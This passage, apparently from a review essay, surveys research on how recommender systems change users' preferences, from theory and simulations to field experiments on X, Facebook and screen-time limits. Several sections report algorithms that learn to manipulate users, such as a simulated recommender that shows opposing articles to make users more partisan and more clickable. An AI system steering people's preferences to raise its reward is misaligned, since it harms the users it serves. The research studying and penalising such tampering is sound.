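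In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version for a person who has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

A system can also gain by making people easier to predict, a point that Ashton and Franklin take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a reader is equally likely to want politics, cooking or sport on any given day, an app that shows her one story a day guesses right a third of the time. If she comes to want only politics, the app guesses right every day and gets three times as many clicks, though she may enjoy the politics no more than she used to enjoy the cooking.

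In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a standard learning algorithm would discover a strategy of this kind. They invented five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and gave each a probability of clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. The most left-wing user started at 40%, 10% and 10%. They built in a rule, loosely based on research about social media, that people who see articles from the opposing side grow keener on their own side's. The algorithm made 30 recommendations to each user. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of these to find out their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and later got more clicks on left-wing ones. It exploited the rule with every user except the centrist.

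A short-sighted system has no such incentive, but it can still change people's preferences. If our reader had initially valued angry news at 7, a system that looked only one week ahead would have chosen the angry feed for that week's clicks and changed her preferences as a result. Short-sightedness can even cause the harm. In an example by Carroll and his co-authors, clickbait gets more clicks now but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always shows clickbait, while one that looks further ahead stops showing it. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

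### Estimating and penalising the changes

Two years before that paper, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that companies forecast how a new recommender would change people before they switch it on. An earlier summary of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), gives making users more predictable as an example of manipulation. Their method has four steps:

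1. Train a model on records of what a feed showed people and what they picked. The model estimates a user's preferences from her history and predicts her next choice from them.
2. Run the new recommender on this model instead of on real people, and see where their preferences go.
3. Compare the result with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers trust not to be very harmful.
4. Train the recommender to get engagement while staying close to the safe shifts.

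Since nobody can observe preferences directly, the first step has to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices.

For the third step they offer two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as suspect. They call this very crude, since people often change their minds without harm. The second is how her preferences would develop "naturally", which would ideally mean how they would develop if she could look through all the content herself. Because nobody can do that, they substitute a recommender that picks items at random.

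They tested the method on simulated users. Each user's tastes are represented by a point on a circle, and users adjust their tastes to what they expect the feed to offer, much like Elster's fox. Users choose less erratically in some regions of the circle, so a recommender can raise engagement by moving them there. The table gives the value of what each recommender showed, measured by three sets of preferences.

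| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-run system got the most engagement, but its users got nothing of value, judged by their initial preferences. It pushed most users' preferences into one small region of the circle. The ordinary short-sighted system pushed them the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-run system did far better by users' initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which a company that depends on advertising might not consider slight.

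These figures assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the researchers instead learned this from 10,000 short histories, the penalised system still performed much better. However, the learned model overestimated the total of the three scores for the ordinary long-run system, giving 8.9 when the true total was 6.3.

The choice of baseline matters more for neutrality than the accuracy of the forecasts does. A random feed isn't the same as no feed. If most of the stories on a platform are angry, a random selection will be angry too, and the method will count its effect on our reader as natural. Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning behind the penalty promising but its execution lacking, partly for this reason. The penalised system also gives equal weight to the three columns of the table. Carroll and his co-authors call this hedging their bets, and argue that ordinary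 systems already involve a choice, because they put no penalty on changing people. They are right, so an operator can't avoid the choice by leaving the penalty out.

### Eight standards for a changing person

The 2024 paper examines which preferences a system should serve when they change. In one example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The first one is worth −100 to him, but once he believes in them, each is worth 100. After three the total is 100, so a system that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him. Bob's original preferences are against ever showing him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, while his preferences as a believer favor always showing them. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no way of acting is best by every set of preferences the person could come to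 have. The calm and angry feeds are another example.

They also observe that a different story with the same numbers can reverse our judgement. If the calm news were pop songs and the angry news were opera, a listener whose numbers for pop and opera went from 6 and 4 to 3 and 9 would have acquired a taste for opera, and most people would be pleased for her. Her numbers are the same as the news reader's, so anyone who approves of one change and not the other is relying on something else.

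Carroll and his co-authors compare eight standards. The table applies them to the newsreader over ten weeks, assuming her preferences would stay at 6 and 4 without a recommender.

| Standard | What the system aims for | Feed it picks for her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Value by her preferences at each moment | Angry | Often rewards changing her |
| Final | Value by her preferences at the end | Angry | Ignores her earlier objections |
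| Initial | Value by her preferences at the start | Calm | Can lock her preferences in |
| Natural shifts | Value by the preferences she would have had without the system | Calm | Can't help her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time value, but without influencing her preferences | Calm | May allow little beyond inaction |
| Myopic | Value at the next step only | Calm | Can still change her, and misses later costs |
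| Privileged | Value by one set of preferences that the designer thinks correct | Depends on the set | The designer has to pick it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Only what every possible set of her preferences rates at least as high as inaction | Depends on what inaction means | May allow only inaction |

According to Carroll and colleagues, reinforcement learning on engagement comes closest to the real-time standard. A company that trains its feed this way has therefore adopted one of the eight standards, whether or not anyone there considered the others.

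The initial standard can reinforce unhealthy preferences, though it seems the safest because it gives the system no direct reason to change anyone. Carroll and his co-authors imagine a man called Charlie who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that served those initial preferences would encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. The standard can also lead a system to change a user's preferences and then ignore the change. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

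The last standard in the table, which is their own proposal, lets the system influence people only when none of their possible selves would object. For the newsreader, the result depends on what "inaction" means. If it means having no app, which is worth zero to her, both feeds are improvements by either set of preferences, and the standard doesn't favor one over the other. If it means staying with the calm feed she already has, the standard rules out the angry feed because it is worse by her original preferences. Carroll and his co-authors acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice.

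The paper concludes that all eight standards either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Designers face a tradeoff between doing only what is unambiguously good, which may be very little, and deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. It still expresses cautious optimism, because people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose wants change. But friends do this partly by judging what is good for each other.

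### Guilty pleasures and mushrooms

One limitation that Carroll and his co-authors mention is that their framework has no direct way to express what a person thinks about having her preferences changed. For Ashton and Franklin, this is the most important thing to know. The guilty pleasure and the guilty hatred are two of the four cases in their scheme:

| | She likes something | She dislikes something |
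|---|---|---|
| She likes this about herself | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| She dislikes this about herself | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

They argue that some users are glad of the change a recommender causes, and that only users' second-order preferences can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. "Causal analysis alone won't cut it," they write. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out on good cooking. He would benefit from a recipe app that led him to like them, but a penalty on all change would prevent this. A change that went against a user's wishes about her future tastes would be bad. The table alone doesn't cover such wishes, because it describes the tastes people have now, and someone can feel guilty about a pleasure without wanting to lose it.

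Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system that knew how an item would change a user could ask her before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. But hardly anyone changes because of one story, so an app would have to ask a reader how she wants several months of stories to change her, and she may not know.

They admit that their proposal has a deeper problem. A recommender could also change people's second-order preferences, and then change their tastes with their approval. They think this may be hard because second-order preferences are more stable. Walking past a fast-food restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. They say it is unknown how easily a feed could change second-order preferences.

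Suppose our newsreader is horrified at first by the idea of becoming someone who craves angry news. Six months later she is glad the feed woke her up, and a little ashamed of how calm she used to be. Her second-order preferences have changed too, so the operator still has to choose between earlier and later preferences, now one level up, as in the regress Watson raised as an objection to Frankfurt. The operator could follow the second-order preferences she had before the feed affected her. That would protect her, but the same rule would protect Charlie's unhealthy thinking if he approved of it at the start. To treat the two differently, someone has to judge that Charlie's later view is an improvement and hers is not.

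### Teaching, acquired tastes and manipulation

Perhaps the operator should look at how a preference changed rather than whether the new one is better. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. The researchers accept learning and deliberate work on one's own character but reject subliminal influence and induced addiction, because these leave people unable to understand correctly why they want what they want. They also warn that a weak second-order preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one, so somebody has to weigh the two.

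Such a test needs no view about whether opera is better for people than pop. The opera listener can say what she now hears in the music, and she knows that she came to like it by listening. An app that invented stories to make our newsreader angry would clearly fail. It is harder to judge an app that shows her only true reports of injustices but chooses them because anger keeps her reading. She learns facts and may have good reason to be angry, but the selection can give her a false idea of how common injustices are. The operator could tell her how the app chooses reports, but Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know how it works, so for them disclosure wouldn't settle the matter.

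Kasirzadeh and Evans give a more exact test. By their definition, a system exploits "user tampering" if it ever makes a recommendation that it would not have made if its choices had no effect on what the user wants later. Applying this test requires no judgment about what is good for the user. But a music app meets the definition if it starts people on easy jazz because they then come to enjoy the harder kind, and so would any good teacher. The test therefore detects steering but can't be used to tell which steering is wrong. An operator could ban all steering to protect users' autonomy, but the system then couldn't help users who want to change their own tastes, such as a man who wants to like mushrooms.

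### What happens to real users

The results so far on how recommenders would affect people's preferences come from mathematics or simulated users, in settings that researchers designed so that changing people would increase the recommender's reward. Experiments with real people have had more mixed results, and most of them measure political opinions or feelings, not preferences about what to see.

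Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a YouTube-like site and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 participants. In three of them, people chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some got three suggestions from the same side and one from the other, while the rest got two of each. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from longer use or on a few susceptible people.

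*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment closer to the example of the calm and angry feeds. When participants saw fewer posts expressing partisan animosity, their anger while using the feed fell by about 5 points, and when they saw more, it rose by about as much. The researchers found no significant effect on emotions after the experiment. They also found no measurable change in how often people opened the app, whereas in the invented example anger increases use.

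The strongest evidence of lasting change comes from an experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The experiment randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, those switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the two parties did not measurably change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities,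 which might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

Showing that people's tastes in content have changed is harder, because the recommender changes as well. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform raised engagement even after it ended. The evidence suggests that much of the lasting increase occurred because the algorithm had learned from what people did during the campaign and rearranged their feeds. An analyst who saw only the higher engagement might have concluded that users' tastes had changed.

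One result of the X experiment avoids this problem, because users choose for themselves which accounts to follow. Among users who started on the newest-first feed, about 8% of those who stayed on it followed a conservative account at the end, compared with nearly 12% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. Users who switched from the algorithmic feed to newest-first showed no comparable change in their opinions, and Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because they kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. An operator who switches off the algorithm so that people see what they chose will therefore still show them posts from some accounts they followed because of the algorithm.

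## Controlled experiments on what users choose and what they would rather choose

In the experiment on X, researchers compared an algorithmic feed with a newest-first one, and neither was designed to show people what they would rather want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built a recommender for that purpose and compared it with one that served people's ordinary inclinations.

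### A paternity scandal and personal finance tips

In an initial training study, 898 people looked at 52 posts of news articles from a large social media platform. They rated on a 100-point scale how much they would "actually" want to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers chose ten articles for which the "actual" and "ideal" answers tended to differ most. They then trained models to predict each person's answers about those ten from their read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42.

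The predictions were rough, missing by about 25 points on average. The article that a model ranked first was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for random guessing.

The main experiment had 6,488 new participants, and the researchers registered their predictions beforehand. Each participant rated the 42 posts and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. Some got the article that the models predicted they would most "actually" want to read, some got the one they would most "ideally" want to read, and the rest got a random one. Participants judged the recommendation, then chose between reading it and reading a random article. Whatever they chose, everyone had to read and rate the recommended article, so the ratings did not come only from people who chose it.

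Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. To compare the two kinds, Khambatta and colleagues used the 2,504 people for whom the models picked different articles. For these people, the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a salacious paternity scandal, and the "actual" model did the opposite. The ratings in the table are on seven-point scales.

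| Measure | Aimed at "actual" preferences | Aimed at "ideal" preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article over a random one | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
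| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All these differences are statistically significant, and ten of the researchers' eleven predictions held. The exception was their prediction that the "actual" recommendations would score higher on how likely people were to read similar articles in future.

### Which readers did better?

A hedonist would prefer the "actual" recommendations, because people enjoyed those articles more, while someone who trusts people's own judgments of whether they are better off would prefer the "ideal" ones. The paper's title uses the second standard, although the discussion includes the concession that aiming at ideals is "not a strictly dominant approach".

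Averaging the ratings still requires choosing how much each scale counts, and the data don't determine that. The "ideal" articles gained 0.71 points on feeling better off and lost 0.50 on enjoyment. Their overall score is therefore higher if the two scales count equally, but lower if enjoyment counts one and a half times as much.

The best argument for the "ideal" articles is that participants themselves judged whether they were better off, which is a question about welfare. Anyone who thought two enjoyable minutes had made her life better could say so. But people may take the question to be about lasting benefits, such as a useful tip about savings, and not consider enjoyment. Some may also be embarrassed to tell a researcher that gossip did them good. The researchers did not check whether anyone who read the finance tips later saved money.

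Economists often measure welfare by what people will pay, and participants said they would pay 35 cents a month more for the "ideal" recommendations. But they stated an amount before reading the article, and nobody had to pay it. In a pilot study, almost half said they would pay nothing.

Requiring everyone to read the article also limits what a company can conclude, because on a real app an article helps only the people who open it. If users behaved as these participants did, 40 in every 100 would open an "ideal" article and 52 would open the other kind, so the "ideal" article would have to benefit each reader 30% more to do as much good overall. The ratings of 3.91 and 3.20 can't be used to tell whether it does, because a seven-point scale has no natural zero. The benefit did not depend on whether people had wanted to read the recommended article, though. Those who had and those who had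 not showed the same pattern on all the measures where the two kinds of recommendation differed.

Reading a single article is also very different from using a feed. Someone who feels better off after one piece about pensions might not feel that way after thirty in a row, and might stop opening the app. The experiment doesn't show how people would feel about either recommender after a month.

### Whose ideal is it?

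In response to the charge of paternalism, Khambatta and colleagues write that ordinary nudges require somebody to decide what is best for everyone, although people may have different ideals. Their models instead learn what each person ideally wants, so a recommender could help people live better lives by their own definition of "better".

Training a recommender on users' ideals is a good answer to the worry that designers will impose their taste in articles. The recommender is neutral about content, since nobody on the research team had to decide that articles about pensions are worthier than articles about paternity suits. But somebody had to decide that users' ideals were the preferences that should count, and users who would rather have the article they enjoy more had no say in that decision.

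Tailoring recommendations to each person's ideals also helped less than the argument suggests. In the training study, the articles that the model picked to match each person's ideals got an average "ideal" rating of 68 out of 100. A designer who gave everyone the single article with the highest average rating would have got 65. People's ideals may have been much alike, or the models may have been poor at telling them apart.

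The "actual" recommender has a weakness too. It learned from what people said they actually wanted, not from clicks or viewing time, so the experiment mainly compares two kinds of stated preference. Revealed preference enters only when participants choose whether to read the recommendation. The "actual" recommendations also weren't very tempting. In the training data, they beat the "ideal" ones by only 4 points out of 100 on how much people actually wanted to read them, and lost by 15 points on how much people ideally wanted to. A company with years of click data could probably find articles that are much harder to resist. Its users might then enjoy their reading more but also regret it more, making the trade-off steeper than in this experiment.

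Participants may also interpret the word "ideally" in different ways. Khambatta and colleagues describe an ideal preference as second-order, meaning one that a person desires to hold. A participant who gives a long report on pension reform 80 out of 100 may wish she were more interested in pensions. She may also mean that she would read it if she had a free afternoon, or that a well-informed person would read it. If she means that she lacks the time, showing her the report on the bus would be a misreading of her rating. Brown also notes that psychologists have raised the possibility that people construct some preferences only when asked. The participant may therefore have had no ideal about pension reports until she saw the slider.

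In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults had one minute to scroll through and interact with a mock feed of eight posts. They then divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. The coins were meant to discourage careless answers. People can give everything worthy a high score on a slider, but with coins they have to give up some of one thing to get more of another. The researchers counted a person as conflicted if she interacted with low-quality news and gave that kind of content one coin or none. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so a single coin isn't much of a rejection. The size of the gap between what people do and what they say they want therefore depends partly on where the researchers draw this line.

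### Time limits that people set for themselves

People can also show what they would rather do by restricting themselves in advance. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads in spring 2020 and installed an app that recorded screen time on their phones. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

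A randomly chosen 60% of participants could use the app to set a daily time limit for each program on their phone. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the program closed. A fifth of these participants could extend the limit at once, while the rest either had to wait two, five or twenty minutes or could not extend it at all. Participants were encouraged in the surveys, but not required, to set limits that matched the use they had said was ideal.

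About 89% of participants who could set limits on their use set one at some point that would have cut into their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the experiment. Over twelve weeks, having the option reduced use of the six targeted apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Use would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day if participants had stuck to their limits, but they often extended them. Roughly half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the option for three weeks.

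Separately, a randomly chosen quarter of participants received a bonus of about $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the programs 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which indicates that using these programs is habit-forming.

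Allcott and colleagues combine the two results to estimate how much use is due to self-control problems:

1. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day. The economists assume that this removed all of the temptation and nothing else.
2. The bonus shows how habits carry over. A cut of one minute a day led to a further cut of about 0.34 minutes in the next three weeks (19 divided by 56). They estimate that the habit behind this effect fades by about 70% every three weeks.
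3. If people cut their use permanently, these later effects add up to 0.34/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.49 minutes for each minute cut. Each further cut weakens the habit in the same way, so the total is 1/(1 − 0.49), or nearly two minutes.
4. Without self-control problems, use would therefore fall by about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of the original 153.

The limits directly reduced use by 16%, while the larger figure of 31% depends on the model. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown as habits weakened. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week, a tension the economists acknowledge. Perhaps people's motivation to use the limits faded. On the other hand, most of the alternative assumptions the economists tried gave a share larger than 31%.

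Individuals differ widely from the average. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When the experiment began, 42% said they used their phones the right amount.

### Choosing in advance as the standard

All these estimates depend on how a self-control problem is defined. Allcott and colleagues say that people have one when they consume more today than they would have chosen in advance. In their model, a person deciding at the moment of use acts as if each hour were worth more to her than it seemed beforehand. They call the difference temptation, estimate it at $1.09 an hour, and leave it out of her welfare, much as the two-self model leaves out the impulsive self's pleasures.

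There is a good case for this standard. Users set the limits themselves, so no designer has to decide how much use is too much. They set them when they aren't choosing whether to watch the next video, and can also consider their work and sleep. Participants kept their limits for weeks, learning what it was like to live with them, and only about 4% opted out permanently. Those who had said at the start that they wanted to use their phones less also reported benefiting more.

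But the same equations and observed behaviour also fit the opposite interpretation. If people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment, as Bernheim and Rangel allow, the extra $1.09 is real enjoyment. The $4.62 or so that Allcott and colleagues estimate each person loses to overuse over three weeks would then be what people lose by limiting themselves. Participants' willingness to pay $4.20 for the limits doesn't show which interpretation is right, because they made that decision in advance too.

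Allcott and colleagues also collected evidence from another point of view, which we need to choose between the interpretations. Both the limits and the bonus reduced signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than intended, and brought people's use closer to what they called ideal. Effects on how people felt were small. The bonus raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. The limits raised it by 0.04, which may be due to chance. Neither had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. So people judged that they had less of a problem, but someone who equates welfare with feeling happy would find little improvement over these few weeks.

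Advance choices can also depend on how researchers elicit them. The surveys walked participants through setting limits, and Allcott and colleagues suspect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this help. Participants may also have wanted to please the researchers. But the economists point out that people kept using the limits for twelve weeks, and that how they valued the bonus implies even larger self-control problems.

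It is also difficult to decide how far in advance people should choose. If our user's limit came with a five-minute delay, she could ask for more time at midnight and decide at five past whether she still wanted it. The policy brief suggests that if temptation passes quickly, a decision about the near future will be closer to what people prefer, so even a short delay can help while leaving them free to change their minds. This seems a sensible compromise, because it gives her considered midnight judgement more weight than a fixed limit would, but less than a button that works at once.

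A company that offers such a tool needs to think only that people may want to bind themselves, and those who don't can ignore it. The brief applies the standard more ambitiously to distinguish "addictive" design features from merely engaging ones. It proposes that a feature is addictive if users choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. Allcott and colleagues hold that addictive features harm long-run well-being, while engaging ones improve it. A regulator who adopted the test would have to accept that claim about welfare and decide what to do about autoplay if 60% of users would refuse it in advance and 40% would keep it. The test may give no answer for teenagers, since the brief notes that their views on how much to use these apps in the long run may still be unsettled.

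The loss comes to about $20 billion a year when extrapolated to all American users, but the brief cites estimates that a single platform brings them benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. People can use something more than they would like and still be much better off for having it. According to the original paper, the data don't allow a full welfare analysis. After a longer period with less screen time, people might find more peace of mind, or they might miss their friends.

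### Feeds that users describe for themselves

The obvious next step is to rank some people's live feeds by engagement and others' by their reflective preferences, then compare how the groups fare after several weeks. An audit by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, gives a reason to try this, since it found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking picked. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have built most of the tools for such an experiment. Their studies show that people can say what they want from a feed and get something closer to it, but do not yet confirm that people enjoy such a feed less but feel better off.

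Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, made a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed as she reads it. She chooses values from a library of 78 to see more or less of, and a language model rates how strongly each post expresses them. In an experiment with 257 people, those given the full library could express what they wanted more precisely than those given only values from a single academic framework. The experiment did not measure whether people were better off with the resulting feed. Kolluri and colleagues excluded from the library any value that can't be detected in a single post, such as diversity of content, so a user who mainly wants variety can't ask for it.

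*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. It surveyed people about their values, used the answers to reorder posts from each person's own X feed, and showed the result beside the platform's engagement ranking. One experiment, with 141 participants, tested whether people could recognise which of two feeds had been ranked by a given value. But people can't tell from a brief side-by-side comparison what using either feed for a month would be like.

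How researchers ask users what they want also makes a difference. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Bluesky users design one feed by writing a description of what they wanted, and another through an interactive interview that helped them notice gaps and awkward cases in their descriptions. Participants significantly preferred the feeds from the interviews. Both feeds followed the same person's stated preferences, so an operator who promises to show users "what they say they want" still has to decide how to ask them. Users in this study could judge the two methods by comparing the resulting feeds, which is a reason to let people try a feed before they commit to it.

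Two other systems that let users describe the Bluesky feed they want have had only small trials. The interview study of *Bonsai* (2025) had 15 participants, and Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) worked with seven people and then ten on *PILOT*. The ten said their experience depended more on whether they could check and repair the results than on how many controls they had. Such trials are useful for design but far too small to detect effects on well-being.

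The best large-scale evidence on stated preferences comes from an experiment that changed which pages people followed rather than how the platform ranked posts. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) gave Facebook users a simple interface that prompted them to actively choose their news pages. The pages they followed became less partisan and closer to their stated preferences. This suggests that some of the gap between the pages people say they prefer and the pages they follow exists because they never actively chose, rather than because they gave in to temptation. If so, an operator can narrow the gap by asking users to choose, without having to favor one of their preferences over another.

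### Feeds that researchers choose for users

Larger experiments on live feeds have usually pursued the researchers' aims. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. The rankings reduced political polarisation without reducing engagement. However, the team reports in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the rankings seem to have made the experience "slightly worse for people" and did not significantly change well-being. A company could adopt such a ranking because less polarisation may be good for society, but it would not be serving its users' preferences by doing so.

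Changes meant to help users can also harm them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 people on the same three platforms for six weeks. For some of them, an extension silently hid posts and comments that a classifier rated as toxic, which roughly means rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group, and they became lonelier. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers, which suggests that the filter also removed news of what those peers were arguing about.

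These users had not asked for the filter, so the experiment doesn't test a stated preference directly. But many people would probably say they would rather see less abuse. A user who asked an app to hide it might feel lonelier afterwards without linking this to the filter, especially as people with the filter were no more likely than others to report a change in their social media experience. The operator would then have to decide whether to keep hiding the posts because she asked for that, or bring them back because she is lonelier.

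## Audits and surveys comparing feeds with what users say they want

Most users never tell an app's operator what they want, as someone does when she asks it to hide abuse. An operator who hopes to respect their wishes therefore has to find out how far the feed departs from them. Milli and colleagues measured this for Twitter, now X, in an audit whose final version appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2025.

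### Twenty tweets and a question

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. Each user installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets selected by Twitter's engagement ranking and covered the screen so that she couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts she followed. On average the two lists had between two and three tweets in common. Each user then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, such as what its author seemed to feel, how it made her feel, and which political side it took, if any. Finally, she was asked whether she wanted to see tweets like it when she used Twitter, and could answer yes, no or indifferent.

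Overall, users wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted engagement-ranked political tweets less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18. On a scale where 1 means a user wanted the tweet, 0 means they were indifferent and −1 means they didn't want it, political tweets averaged about 0.52 among the newest tweets and 0.47 among the engagement-ranked ones. On balance, then, users still wanted the political tweets that the engagement ranking picked. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking.

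The tweets themselves differed more than the ratings did. Engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the opposing political side, by 0.24. About 8.5% of the newest tweets expressed such hostility, and the engagement ranking raised that share by about three percentage points. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) likewise found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

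Milli and colleagues expected readers to feel happier and less angry with the engagement ranking, because companies test rankings by whether users come back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. A hedonist comparing the two feeds would have to weigh these feelings against one another.

### Ranking by users' answers

The researchers then simulated a feed that ranks by stated preference. They scored each user's roughly twenty tweets by that user's answers, kept the ten with the highest scores and broke ties at random. The table also includes a variant that breaks ties by ranking hostile tweets lower. All figures are differences from the newest-first feed, in standard deviations.

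| Measure | Engagement | Users' answers | Users' answers, ties broken against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much users wanted the tweets | 0.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Anger that authors expressed | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Happiness that readers felt | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

The first row was bound to favour the new rankings, since the researchers measured success by the same answers they had used to rank the tweets. A platform would have to predict those answers and would get some wrong. The other rows are more informative. Ranking by users' answers produced a much less angry feed than ranking by engagement, though still slightly angrier than a newest-first feed.

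Partisanship fell mostly because users turned down tweets from the other side, and hostility fell mostly because they turned down attacks on their own side. They kept attacks on their opponents, which made up 34% of political tweets in the engagement feed and 33% in the feed based on their answers. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they left readers feeling about either side.

Showing users politics from people they agree with is not a failure if the ranking is supposed to give them what they say they want, because many of them apparently want this. Someone who hoped the ranking would improve public debate has more reason to be disappointed.

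The small pool of tweets may explain part of the result. Milli and colleagues could choose from only about twenty tweets per user, and the engagement-based feed had supplied around half of those. A user who would have welcomed a courteous tweet from the other side may not have been shown one. A real platform has far more tweets to choose from, so the same ranking might remove less content from the other side there.

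### Breaking ties against hostile tweets

For the variant, the researchers subtracted half a point from every tweet that expressed hostility to the opposing side. A hostile tweet that the user wanted then scored 0.5, still above any tweet she was indifferent to. The penalty therefore affected only the order of tweets to which she had given the same answer. As Milli and colleagues explain, this variant satisfies users' answers as well as the original does. But attacks on the user's opponents fell to 17% of political tweets, about half the earlier share.

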